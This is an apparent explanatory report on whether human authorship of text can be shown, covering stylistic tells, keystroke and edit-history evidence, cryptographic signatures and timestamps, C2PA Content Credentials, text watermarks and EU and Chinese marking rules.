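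Mezeklieva tested what happens when people and models keep reacting to each other. Participants in a chain each edited a news article to make it read as more human, then passed it on. Each had to make the text distinguishable from the output of a simulated model that had already adopted the previous participants' tricks. In every round, participants found edits they thought helped, but they judged this themselves, so readers might not have agreed. Errors increased only slightly, and only in the early rounds. Vocabulary became steadily less varied, leaving plainer and more repetitive wording that is hardly distinctive.

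Doing the opposite of whatever AI does is also predictable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How the AI Writing Panic Is Making Us All Worse Writers* argues that nobody can be weird at random, and that the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, for example, is especially easy to imitate because of his oddities.

### Writers who expect a detector

Some writers may sound more human without using any trick. For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Daniel Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot available. He told 12 of them that an AI detector would analyse their submissions. Then 251 judges compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time.

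Both groups used the same AI, and most people in each pasted in one of its replies almost word for word. The judges didn't know this, so their choices show which texts seemed human but are weak evidence of how much of the writing people had done. Warned writers spent longer on the task and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, but their pieces didn't differ noticeably from the others in sentence length, contractions or use of "I", so it isn't clear what the judges noticed.

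One warned writer ignored the chatbot, and the judges picked that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the warned group's figure falls to about 52%. The statistical test also treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 pieces by 21 people whom Tabach recruited largely through his own network. The warning may therefore have had a smaller effect than it seems, or none. Unlike students, these writers also faced no consequences from a detector's verdict.

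### Private quirks and familiar voices

Stanford Humanities Center's *When Clarity Starts to Sound Like AI, Democracy Is in Trouble* argues that a model can learn any sign of style shared widely enough to work in public. This leaves only private signs, which, according to the essay, will probably work "only for a while".

Suppose Ruth and Tomas have called the office printer Gerald for years, and Ruth's condolence letter to Tomas mentions Gerald. The name is good evidence that the letter came from Ruth, because an impersonator wouldn't know the joke. It isn't evidence that she composed the letter herself, because she could have given the name to a chatbot, or her AI agent could have found it in her old emails. A private quirk is as hard to fake as the history behind it is to obtain, and Ruth and her software already have that history.

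Habitual misspellings can also be faked. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) describes software from before ChatGPT that collected the misspellings in a person's texts and could reuse them when imitating that person. Misspellings usually weren't the most important part of the imitation, but copying them took little more than replacing correct spellings with the person's own errors.

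A sudden change in someone's writing style is better evidence of AI use than a consistent style is of human authorship. A writer in Johannesburg describes in The Atlantic (2026) how a mechanic who had always texted in curt shorthand suddenly answered in the smooth voice of AI. The change is strong evidence that AI wrote or reworked the message, although he might have asked a relative for help. His usual shorthand would have been weaker evidence that he wrote the message himself, because he could have given a chatbot twenty old texts and asked it to match them. Models trained on an established author's books can already imitate much harder styles well enough to get past detectors.

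Comparing voices therefore catches people who don't bother to hide their use of AI, and it requires earlier writing that the person is known to have produced alone. A columnist has years of such writing from before 2022, while a student starting university in 2026 may have almost none. As more people write with AI, more of the samples will be partly AI-written.

### First-hand detail

Vermes's *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They're Not AI* quotes a psychologist's claim in *TIME* that readers are hungry for "oddly specific details" that AI can't quite mimic. But these details only help if readers can check them. Jakesch and colleagues found that family stories didn't help readers recognize human writing, because a model can invent such stories as easily as a person can remember them. Public references don't help either. Ryan Johnson, a financial adviser in Michigan who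 used to draft his blog posts with AI, now includes obscure quotations from the television series *The Office*, and readers still ask whether he is using it.

The pears in Ruth's letter are better evidence, because Tomas knows that his father grew them and gave them away. A model would be very unlikely to guess that detail unless someone had told it about the visit. Ruth can include it with almost no effort because she was there, while someone who had never met the father would have to find it out. Such details are also harder to fake at scale, because a person writing to a thousand bereaved families would need a different true story for each one. This would be easier for an organisation that holds records on all of them.

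The pears prove that somebody supplied a true memory, which supports part of the claim that Ruth chose the ideas. Her agent could still have found the memory in a message she sent after the visit. Or she could have given it to a chatbot and had it write the sentence, though that may hardly matter to a friend who wants to know that Ruth remembered his father. An examiner testing how well Ruth writes would learn nothing from the pears, and a stranger reading an online review would have no way to check a detail like that.

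### What honest writers give up

Harvard told the *Journal* that her forced slang felt "icky". In *Dine ’n em-dash*, the web designer admits to replacing well-used dashes with commas so that suspicious readers wouldn't flag the text. The Stanford essay describes putting some original writing through GPTZero, which labelled it AI-generated and offered to humanize it. The humanized version passed as entirely human, but its meaning was blurrier and it sounded nothing like the original.

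Deliberate errors can also hurt people's chances of being hired. In the 2021 experiment, job seekers who got help with spelling and grammar were more likely to be hired, which suggests that employers penalised mistakes at least until ChatGPT arrived. Attitudes may have changed since, but an applicant can't know whether a particular recruiter sees typos as a sign of human writing. *Typos* quotes a language expert who says that perfect grammar matters much more with clients than in an internal chat message. It also warns that people judge members of underestimated groups more harshly for their mistakes.

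A chief executive can send a misspelled note because nobody doubts that he can spell, which is the joke behind Sinceerly's "CEO" setting. The same mistake from someone writing in her second language may confirm a reader's doubts about her English, but if she corrects it with AI, she risks being accused of generating the whole text. Writers with dyslexia face a similar choice. In Fast Company Middle East's *This ‘anti-Grammarly’ AI tool adds typos to your emails on purpose*, one of them calls typos their biggest nightmare after years of learning that errors look careless.

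The main worry in the Stanford essay is for writers nobody knows. Plain, clear prose used to let a stranger put an argument to people who didn't share her background or sense of humour. The essay describes students who now lean back and exchange glances when they hear something careful and composed. A first-time newspaper contributor can't allay that suspicion with a familiar voice or a private joke, because readers don't know her.

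## Can a record of the writing process show who composed the text?

A first-time contributor whose readers don't know her voice can still use a process record to show them how her text came about. The record could be drafts, a document's edit history or a log of every keystroke. Its value doesn't depend on whether the finished wording sounds human.

### What the software records

Many writers already have a rough record of their process because Google Docs saves timestamped versions of a document, which anyone with editing rights can view. A keystroke log is much more detailed. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs in a web page and records when the writer presses and releases each key, where her cursor is, how long she paused beforehand, and whether she typed, deleted or pasted. Researchers look for patterns in these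 logs, such as insertions into earlier sentences and pauses of two seconds or more, which they usually take as a sign of planning.

Software has to log keystrokes while the person writes, because nobody can recover a key log from a finished document. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point this out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, which introduces Cursive, a logging product made by Thibault's company.

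A log of the writing process can show that someone pasted in a whole essay, but it is much weaker evidence about AI text added a phrase at a time. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, examined 1,331 logs of students' programming work from 2019 and found that only 0.2% contained a single insertion of more than 100 characters. They then simulated people who paste in AI text and edit it lightly. Their software separated these simulations almost perfectly from 1,447 real sessions in which writers could accept suggestions from GPT-3, and misclassified only one real session as wholesale pasting. But it did poorly at distinguishing writers who used many suggestions from those who used almost none, and 93% of the characters that came from the AI survived into the final documents.

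Advice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County suggests that instructors accept work only in Google Docs and only if they are named editors of the document. They can then inspect any version history at random and interview the student about it. Fritz (2026), in *Using Google Doc ‘Versions’ to Detect Student Originality vs. AI Abuse*, was still presenting the method to other universities in June 2026. The plagiarism-detection company Turnitin offers Clarity, a writing space that logs keystrokes. Evisions' *Turnitin Attempts to Solve AI Cheating* objects that keystroke logging answers only one question, "did the student type this?", but concedes that a submitted paper doesn't answer the others either.

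### Clearing an accused writer

Edit histories have helped clear students whom detectors wrongly flagged. Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI* describes the case of William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis. His professor found his take-home history exam too general, ran it through a detector, gave him a zero and referred him for academic dishonesty. Quarterman had written the exam in Google Docs, and the edit history showed him working on it over two or three hours. His family also showed that the same detector flagged parts of the Book of Genesis. The university cleared him, but he doubts that a student without the free legal advice he got from his parents would have fared as well.

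Leigh Burrell, a computer science student at the University of Houston-Downtown, got a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade in a writing course, The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) reported. Her Google Docs history showed that she had drafted and revised the work over two days. She sent the university a 15-page file of time-stamped screenshots and notes and got her grade back, according to the same *New York Times* story as reprinted on Magzter.

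Drafts don't always settle who composed a text. In *AI and academic misconduct*, the OIA, the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, describes a postgraduate who denied using AI and supplied earlier versions of an essay. The university upheld the charge because the essay cited sources that didn't exist. The ombudsman was concerned that the university hadn't explained why it found the drafts unpersuasive, and the case ended with an offer to reconsider it from the beginning. Earlier versions show that a text developed, but an invented reference is still evidence of AI use.

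Quarterman's and Burrell's edit histories were strong evidence partly because nobody had told them to keep a record. In signalling theory, their edit histories were cues. A student who expects nobody to look has little reason to spend hours faking a draft, so most cheats would just paste in the text.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of honest students who write in Google Docs have a history of gradual work, but only 10% of students who submit AI text do. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a professor who was at even odds after a detector's flag would be 90% sure that the student was honest after seeing such a history. Now suppose the university announces that it will inspect every history, and the 10% rises to 60% because more students type out the AI text. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the professor would be only 60% sure.

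Certifying authorship is therefore harder than clearing an accused student. The student has to cast doubt on a particular charge, often that a chatbot produced the essay in seconds, and a record of two days of edits does that well. A certificate has to convince a reader who has no other evidence and hold up against people who knew in advance what the checker would look for. A student who wrote in a program that keeps no history can't provide a certificate, but that isn't evidence that she cheated.

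### Twelve minutes of copying

Someone can make a convincing writing record for an AI essay by reading it from one screen and typing it on another. Copying a 500-word essay at 40 words a minute takes twelve and a half minutes, while composing one might take an hour or more. A credible signal should take more effort than it is worth for a faker but not for an honest writer. Here the honest writer spends about five times as long as the faker. A university could require an hour of recorded work, but a copyist could spread the twelve minutes of typing over that hour while doing something else.

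As with handwritten letters, the work of copying out AI text would discourage someone who wanted to flood a website with it, but would hardly deter a student with one essay due.

In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (January 2026), David Condrey argues that many detection systems mistake evidence that a person typed a text for evidence that the person composed it. Condrey runs Writerslogic, a company that develops technology for verifying authorship, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He considers software that looks only at the timing of keystrokes. If a person takes the same time to type a given string of letters whether she is inventing it or copying it, the software receives the same data in both cases, so the timing carries no information about who composed the text.

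Real people don't type in exactly the same way in both cases, because they pause to think when they compose. Condrey estimates how much this helps with a standard formula:

lowest possible error = Φ(−d/2)

Here d is the difference between the average composer and the average copyist, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. He measures how irregular the gaps between keystrokes are. In an earlier study of people copying set phrases, d was about 1.28, which gives an error of at least 26%. For students who copied out ChatGPT's answers, d was only 0.14, which gives an error of about 47%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

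Software can also forge human keystroke timing without anyone typing. Condrey's forgeries passed as human at least 99.8% of the time with each of the five classifiers he tested.

### What copyists do differently

The 26% figure applies to one measure of rhythm, and other measures do better. Crossley and colleagues compared 500 essays that people had composed with 500 that other people had copied out. On average, the people composing paused for longer, inserted 308 characters into earlier text and deleted 115 words, while those copying inserted 11 characters and deleted 17 words. Software that combined 65 such measures misclassified three of the 300 essays held back for testing.

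The copyists in that experiment were paid to copy word for word and had no reason to hide it. They were also copying essays by people, and *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) points out that the experiment didn't explicitly test cheating with AI. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues came closer to real cheating in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025), where students answered questions alone, then copied out ChatGPT's answers. Their best software for this task missed 4% of the copied work and flagged 12% of the honest work. At that rate, a university checking 800 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

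Mehta and colleagues studied the same group of students for whom Condrey calculates an error of 47%. Their software did much better because it also counted deletions and examined the words, which Condrey's calculation omits. But it performed poorly when people reworded ChatGPT's answers as they typed. Its lowest error in that test was about 17%, for both honest and assisted work. The Korean study, in which 69 people composed, paraphrased and copied text, also found paraphrase the hardest to detect. When Mehta and colleagues trained one of their programs on two other collections of typing, neither involving AI, it classified about 95% of the AI-assisted work as honest.

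The copyists in these experiments weren't trying to look as if they were composing. A student who knows the software counts deletions can make some on purpose, just as she can add typos to a finished essay.

### Tying the record to the content

Condrey's own reply is to compare the timing of the typing with the content of the text. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) starts from the idea that someone composing hesitates before a difficult passage because she still has to work it out, while a copyist already has the words, so her speed depends mostly on her fingers. The proposed test scores how difficult each word is, for instance by how surprising it is after the words before it, and checks whether longer pauses come before harder words. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), Condrey gives 0.35 to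 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying.

Those ranges come from different people doing different tasks, and he acknowledges that someone still needs to test the same people both composing and copying. He also trained software on seven keystroke measures, including a stand-in for this one, using essays by 4,971 writers and four kinds of fake. Given one genuine session and one fake, it ranked the genuine one as more human 83% of the time. Getting about one pair in six wrong is too many errors for a disciplinary hearing.

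He concedes that a determined cheat could rehearse a text until her pauses looked natural. He estimates that this preparation would take 30 to 60 minutes for 1,500 words, which he says is comparable to composing the document from scratch. But at an hour per 500 words, composing it would take three hours, while preparing and typing the fake would take 68 to 98 minutes. Even if faking an essay took just as long, a student who can't write a good one would still gain from it.

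Revision paths are a second kind of content-based evidence. A composer may write a clause, delete half of it, and go back to change an earlier word, while a copyist mostly moves forward and fixes slips. A checker can look at whether the changes alter the meaning or only correct the typing. Condrey's January paper also proposes interrupting the draft with questions, such as asking the writer to summarise the argument so far or explain why she chose an example. Someone who has only copied the text should answer slowly or badly. But these questions interrupt honest writers too, and a student working alone at home could have the chatbot answer them, so they would work better in a supervised room.

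Several teams apparently independent of Condrey's company have tested keystroke evidence in general, and their results support his claim that revision helps to separate people composing text from ordinary copyists. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested his claim that pauses are linked to difficulty.

Even a perfect test of who composed a text would not show where its ideas came from, which readers may also want to know. In *Reviewing students’ version histories for AI*, an instructor describes students who had a chatbot do their brainstorming, research and outlining, which his rules allowed, and then wrote their own sentences to fit its detailed outline. Their histories would show real composition, but many of the ideas were the chatbot's. The table shows what a full keystroke log would probably contain for the five ways of producing a text, this case, and one other.

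| How the text came about | What the log would probably contain |
|---|---|
| Written unaided at the keyboard | long pauses, many insertions and deletions |
| Human draft polished by AI | the same, then a large replacement near the end |
| AI draft edited by a human | one large paste, then small changes |
| AI text copied out by a human | steady typing from beginning to end, few changes |
| Text written and sent by an AI agent alone | no typing, or forged typing |
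| Own sentences on an AI outline | long pauses, many insertions and deletions |
| Own draft on paper, then typed up | steady typing from beginning to end, few changes |

A log of the writing process can't show whether the writer worked unaided or from an AI outline, or whether typed-up text came from a chatbot or the writer's own notebook.

### Proving a session looked human without revealing it

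Sharing a keystroke log reveals every hesitation and abandoned sentence. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green one that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. A guesser would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so after twenty correct answers your friend will believe that the balls differ in colour, although he still won't know which is red.

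Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, applies the idea to writing. Process attestation means producing checkable evidence about how somebody made a text, and his version works as follows:

1. A program on the writer's own computer records her typing. Every 30 seconds it makes a checkpoint containing a dozen or so measures of her typing behaviour.
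2. Meanwhile the computer works through a chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Nobody can speed this up by running the steps side by side, so the chain shows that time really passed.
3. The program links each checkpoint to the previous one and to a short code computed from the changes in the text. Altering one checkpoint later would mean redoing all those after it.
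4. The program locks the measures in a mathematical version of a sealed envelope. The writer can't change what is inside, and nobody else can read it.
5. It then computes a proof that the sealed values obey certain rules. Each measure must fall within the normal human range, the times must be in order, and the chain and the codes must fit together.
6. A university or publisher checks the proofs. It learns whether each checkpoint passed and how long the session supposedly lasted, but sees no keystrokes, exact times or drafts.

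A one-hour session has 120 checkpoints. Computing the proofs took 23 seconds on a recent Apple computer, and checking one takes about eight thousandths of a second. Condrey says the proof certifies that some human composed the text, but it doesn't show which one.

That claim is stronger than the method supports, because a person copying out a chatbot's essay also types within the normal human range. To detect copying, Condrey adds a separate test of how much the writer revised. In his analysis, it misclassified 4.1% of genuine writers as copyists and 6.3% of copyists as genuine writers. The test requires writers to disclose statistics about their edits, so they lose some of the privacy that the proof gave them. His two March papers also report different numbers of writers in the collection behind the 4.1% figure, 10 in one and 143 in the other.

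Condrey tested the system only against simulated cheating. The basic version almost always accepted a forger who knew its rules. The extra checks he proposes performed much better, but also only in simulations. He doesn't solve the case where someone composes part of a document and pastes AI passages into the rest. He plans trials with real writers and independent attackers but doesn't claim to have run them.

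The cryptography keeps the evidence private and makes it hard to alter afterwards, but it can't make the evidence more informative. If a keystroke log can't show whether someone composed the text or copied it, a cryptographic proof about that log can't show it either.

### Surveillance, access and the paper draft

Records of the writing process would raise privacy concerns even if they were perfect evidence of authorship. Condrey cites research that links typing rhythm to early Parkinson's disease, and a study that recognised emotional states from it with 77% to 88% accuracy. Typing rhythm can also identify a person across documents. Without a way to prove authorship that protects their privacy, anxious students reveal much more than their typing rhythm. The Star describes students who record their screens for hours while doing homework. In an ABC report that RNZ (2025) republished, a student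 paramedic who described being wrongly accused by Australian Catholic University said that a university has no warrant to request a search history, but that someone facing the cost of repeating a unit will "just do what they want".

The writer's freedom to refuse monitoring matters as much as what the software collects. Condrey's paper on pauses says students should be free to refuse without losing marks, and should have an alternative such as defending their work orally. But his zero-knowledge paper assumes that institutions require the proof and treat a missing one as a failure. An honest writer who values her privacy would then have to accept monitoring or appear to have cheated.

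Some honest writers would fail the check even if they agreed to be recorded. A person who dictates produces no keystrokes while composing, and a screen reader or an eye-controlled keyboard changes the timing of every entry. Slow typists, people with motor impairments and people writing in a second language may pause for reasons other than difficult thinking. Condrey names all these groups and says his method needs separate testing before anyone uses it on them. He also cites a study of large writing assessments in which keystroke-based detection showed negligible differences in fairness between demographic groups, which is encouraging for people who type in the usual way.

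Davalos and Zhang would use a suspicious log only to start a conversation. They want students to know in advance what the software records and to see the same timeline as their teachers. They also recommend measuring false positives for different groups before anyone relies on the system. A large paste, they say, can have innocent explanations, such as drafting in another program, dictation or a template from the instructor.

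A log of the writing process is least helpful to an honest writer who drafts on paper, because typing up her own draft produces the same log as copying someone else's. In *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019), people wrote freely, then copied out their own essays and essays by others. The software distinguished free writing from both kinds of copying, so a typist working from her own draft looked like a typist working from someone else's. The writer's notebook, with its crossings-out and arrows, would be better evidence, though a patient cheat could also fill a notebook from a chatbot.

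## What can cryptography prove about where a text came from?

Cryptography can tie a text to a particular key or date, but it doesn't record how the text was written. Phones already use it to check that an update came from the manufacturer and wasn't altered on the way. The same tools work on a letter or an essay, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, which limits what they can prove about the author.

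### Signing one word

Suppose Ruth wants to send Tomas the word PEARS and let him check that it came from her. Software would do the arithmetic, but small numbers show how the method works.

She starts with a hash, a short code computed from a text. A toy version adds up each letter's place in the alphabet, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. PEARS gives 16 + 5 + 1 + 18 + 19 = 59, so its hash is 26. PEAR gives 40, so its hash is 7.

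This toy hash function is easy to fool, because SPEAR has the same letters and so the same hash. Real hash functions scramble the text so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A common one, SHA-256, turns any text, whether a word or a novel, into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

A digital signature also needs a pair of keys. Ruth keeps the number 7 secret and publishes the numbers 3 and 33.

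1. Ruth computes the hash of PEARS, which is 26.
2. She raises 26 to the power of her secret 7, which gives 8,031,810,176. She divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 5. That is her signature.
3. She sends Tomas the word PEARS and the number 5.
4. Tomas raises 5 to the power of the public 3, which gives 125. He divides by 33, and the remainder is 26.
5. He computes the hash of the word he received. If it is also 26, the signature fits. If somebody has changed the word to PEAR, he gets 7 and knows that something is wrong.

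Anyone can do Tomas's check, but making the signature requires the secret 7. With numbers this small, a forger could work out the 7 in a minute. Real keys of this kind replace 33 with a number of 600 digits or more, and nobody has published a practical way to work out the secret key from that number.

The signature ties a key to exact words. Tomas still needs a reason to think the key is Ruth's. For example, she may have given him the public numbers in person.

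### Adding a date

A trusted timestamp ties exact words to a date. Ruth sends the hash of her text to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the combination with its own key and sends it back. The service never sees the text. Years later, anyone with the text can recompute the hash and check the service's signature.

C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, calls such a stamp "proof of existence". It shows that the text existed by that time, but not when it was written or who wrote it. Ruth could stamp a poem today that she wrote at school, or one that Tomas wrote.

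### What a signature adds to a name

Ruth can copy a chatbot's letter, sign it and stamp it, and every check will succeed. Signing is as easy for her as for someone who wrote every word, so a valid signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 against a person passing off AI text. If her AI agent has access to her key, it can sign letters she has never seen. A signature therefore doesn't show that a person read the words, and showing that a key belongs to a person at all requires a different kind of credential.

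Signatures make impersonation harder. Nobody without Ruth's key can send Tomas a letter that passes as signed by her. She also can't easily claim that somebody altered a letter she signed, though she can claim that somebody stole her key. This makes it easier to hold her accountable, and "a human wrote this" implies that someone is accountable. Signing can also raise the expected penalty for lying, because readers can link everything she signs to the same name.

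### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are C2PA's standard for packaging these tools into a record, called a manifest, that travels with a file. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes three main parts of a manifest. Assertions are statements about the content, such as which program made it. A claim groups the assertions, and a signature covers the claim. A hash of the content ties the manifest to one version of it.

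A chatbot company could sign a manifest stating that its model generated a letter, and readers would have little reason to doubt it. Ruth could sign one stating that she wrote her letter without AI. The signature would prove that she made the statement, but she could sign a false statement just as easily as a true one. A word processor could sign instead, but it can record only what somebody typed or pasted, so its manifest would have the same weaknesses as any record of the writing process.

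A photograph or PDF file has room for a manifest, but plain text, such as a chat message, is only a string of characters. C2PA therefore stores the manifest in the text as variation selectors, a set of 256 invisible Unicode characters that normally control which form of a character software displays. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can turn each byte of the manifest into one selector. A 3,000-byte manifest would add about 3,000 invisible characters to a message of any length.

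The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, describes it as a last resort. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, another library, covers the alternatives in version 2.4 of the standard. A signer can put the manifest in a comment in source code, in the HTML of a web page, or in an online repository.

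The invisible characters survive copying and pasting if the person copies the whole message and the receiving program keeps them, but they are lost if someone retypes the text or takes a screenshot. Correcting a comma leaves the manifest in place, but the hash no longer matches the text. Someone hiding the use of AI can delete the invisible characters with a line of code, so a missing manifest isn't evidence that a human wrote the text.

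Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) objected in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks the Unicode standard's rules for variation selectors. They suspected that the European Union's AI Act was driving the urgency, and expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should be exempt from the Act's marking rules. They conceded that the method is unlikely to disrupt text search or display, which was an objection to earlier schemes.

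In late 2026, provenance marking for text is still well behind marking for other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) described Content Credentials and a watermark called SynthID for images in May. OpenAI added the watermark to audio in July. It did not announce marking for text until October, when it announced a watermark for the EU only. The EU's code of practice on marking, published in June, states that free-form text "cannot transport metadata". It requires signed metadata for text inside a PDF, Word or HTML file, and accepts a watermark alone for plain text.

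### Text older than fluent AI

For old writing, a date is better evidence of human authorship than any feature of the wording. If a trusted service timestamped an essay in 2015, no modern language model wrote it. Forging that timestamp today would require stealing the service's old key, corrupting the service or breaking the underlying cryptography. A printed copy that a library catalogued in 2015 is equally good evidence and needs no cryptography. Neither kind of evidence requires extra work from an honest writer, since the record already exists.

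Nakajima and Mizuno relied on a cut-off date when they needed abstracts that were certainly written by humans to test detectors. The safe cut-off depends on the kind of text. ChatGPT made fluent AI text widely available in November 2022, but readers could already mistake short profiles written by models of GPT-3's generation for human writing. A 2021 date is therefore stronger evidence of human authorship for a novel than for a dating profile.

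To be credible, a text's date has to come from someone other than the writer. A blog's owner can change the date on a post, so an independent archive's copy is much better evidence. An old date also doesn't show who wrote the text, because someone could publish a forgotten essay from 1987 under her own name.

Cryptographic timestamps are almost no help with new writing, because nothing written in December 2026 can carry a genuine date from 2015, before AI wrote fluently. A novelist who timestamped a draft in 2019 can prove which passages she had by then, but not how she wrote the chapters she has added since.

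### How a watermark works

Signatures and timestamps depend on someone choosing to attach them. A watermark is a pattern that an AI provider builds into the model's choice of words, so it marks the machine's text without requiring anything of human writers.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a design that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, a secret key and the previous token determine a random split of the vocabulary into two halves, and the program makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. After "a bag of", it might favour "pears" over "apples". The split changes with the previous token, so a reader sees no pattern.

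Someone with the key can repeat the splits and count the favoured tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will hit the favoured half about half the time by chance. The standard test measures how far a text departs from that:

score = (favoured tokens found − favoured tokens expected) ÷ √(number of tokens × ½ × ½)

A text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. If the checker finds 140, the score is (140 − 100) ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. Roughly one human text in a hundred million would score that high.

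The score depends on length. At a 70% share of favoured tokens, a text of 50 tokens scores 2.8 and one of 25 scores 2.0. Predictable passages also carry less of the watermark, because few next words are plausible when a model is quoting a proverb.

Unlike a manifest, a watermark survives retyping and even copying out by hand, because the pattern is in the words. Changing the words weakens it. If somebody replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random, each test is unaffected only if both the token and the one before it remain, which happens 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the time. The expected count falls from 140 to about 122.5, and the score to about 3.2. If the checker accepts one false alarm per hundred human texts, the cut-off is about 2.3, so this text would usually still be flagged as watermarked.

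### Watermarks in use

The watermark OpenAI announced in October 2026 seems much fainter than the one in that example, or at least more fragile. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages when OpenAI set it to flag 1% of human text. After a quarter of the words were changed, it caught 17%.

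Providers have a reason to keep watermarks faint, since strongly favoring certain tokens would worsen the model's wording. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. Both can be true if faint watermarks are harmless and strong ones are not.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for a school, and is about 50 times the rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram. A checker could require a higher score before flagging a text, but would then miss more AI text.

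The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence than its presence. This table uses OpenAI's figures to compare how often a check finds nothing in human and in AI text:

| Source of the AI text | Human texts with no watermark found | AI texts with no watermark found | Likelihood ratio for a human author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked model, 200 tokens, unedited | 99% | 20% | 5 |
| Same, with a quarter of the words changed | 99% | 83% | 1.2 |
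| Model without a watermark | 99% | 99% | 1 |

Someone who wants to avoid the watermark can reach the last row in several ways. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan covers text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, while developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose whether to include the watermark. People can also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, on their own computers. They then control how the model picks tokens and can leave the watermark out.

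The cheapest forgery still costs cents, and forgers can also use humanizers. A humanizer that replaces far more than a quarter of the words should leave little of the watermark, and it can rewrite the text with a model that adds no watermark.

A detected watermark shows only that a watermarked model chose many of the words. If Ruth gives ChatGPT a detailed outline of her own ideas, the resulting letter could carry the same watermark as one she requested with a five-word prompt.

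### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible, and must work across different companies' systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

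In July 2026 the EU adjusted the timetable in an amendment to the Act, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the resulting dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking by AI systems new to the EU market, and labelling of certain published AI text |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems that were on the market before 2 August |
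| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can meet these duties. They must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but not anything shorter, so Ruth's dozen lines of condolence probably wouldn't need a mark. The code also requires companies to test whether their marks survive paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate attempts to remove them.

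Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had accepted the section on marking (European Commission, 2026). The published list for that section doesn't include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They could comply in another way, but would have to show the authorities that it was adequate.

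Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) don't require a mark on grammar corrections, minor stylistic polishing, translations or source code. They do require one on summaries and on rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. These rules roughly separate Ruth's smoothed draft from a letter the chatbot wrote, but an AI translation can be unmarked even though a machine chose every word. Companies also don't have to mark text that their systems generated before 2 August 2026.

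Readers get a visible label only in narrower circumstances. Anyone who publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person or organisation has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields notes that publishers must document their review process but need not record each review. A newspaper could therefore publish a wholly AI-written editorial without a label, and the missing label would show at most that someone takes responsibility for the text.

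China's rules depend more on visible labels. Since September 2025, its labelling measures have required AI services to put a notice on generated text that the public might mistake for human writing, and to add a hidden label to the metadata of generated files. A user can ask for text without the visible notice, but is then responsible for labelling it. People who post AI content online must declare it. Someone can still copy the text, without its notice, into a private letter.

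California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to build hidden disclosures into AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. A 2025 amendment delayed the act's start from January to August 2026.

### Does marking machines make unmarked text more credible?

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) writes that the EU rules should, "in theory", help people see which content AI has touched and which it hasn't. Whether they do depends on how much AI text goes unmarked.

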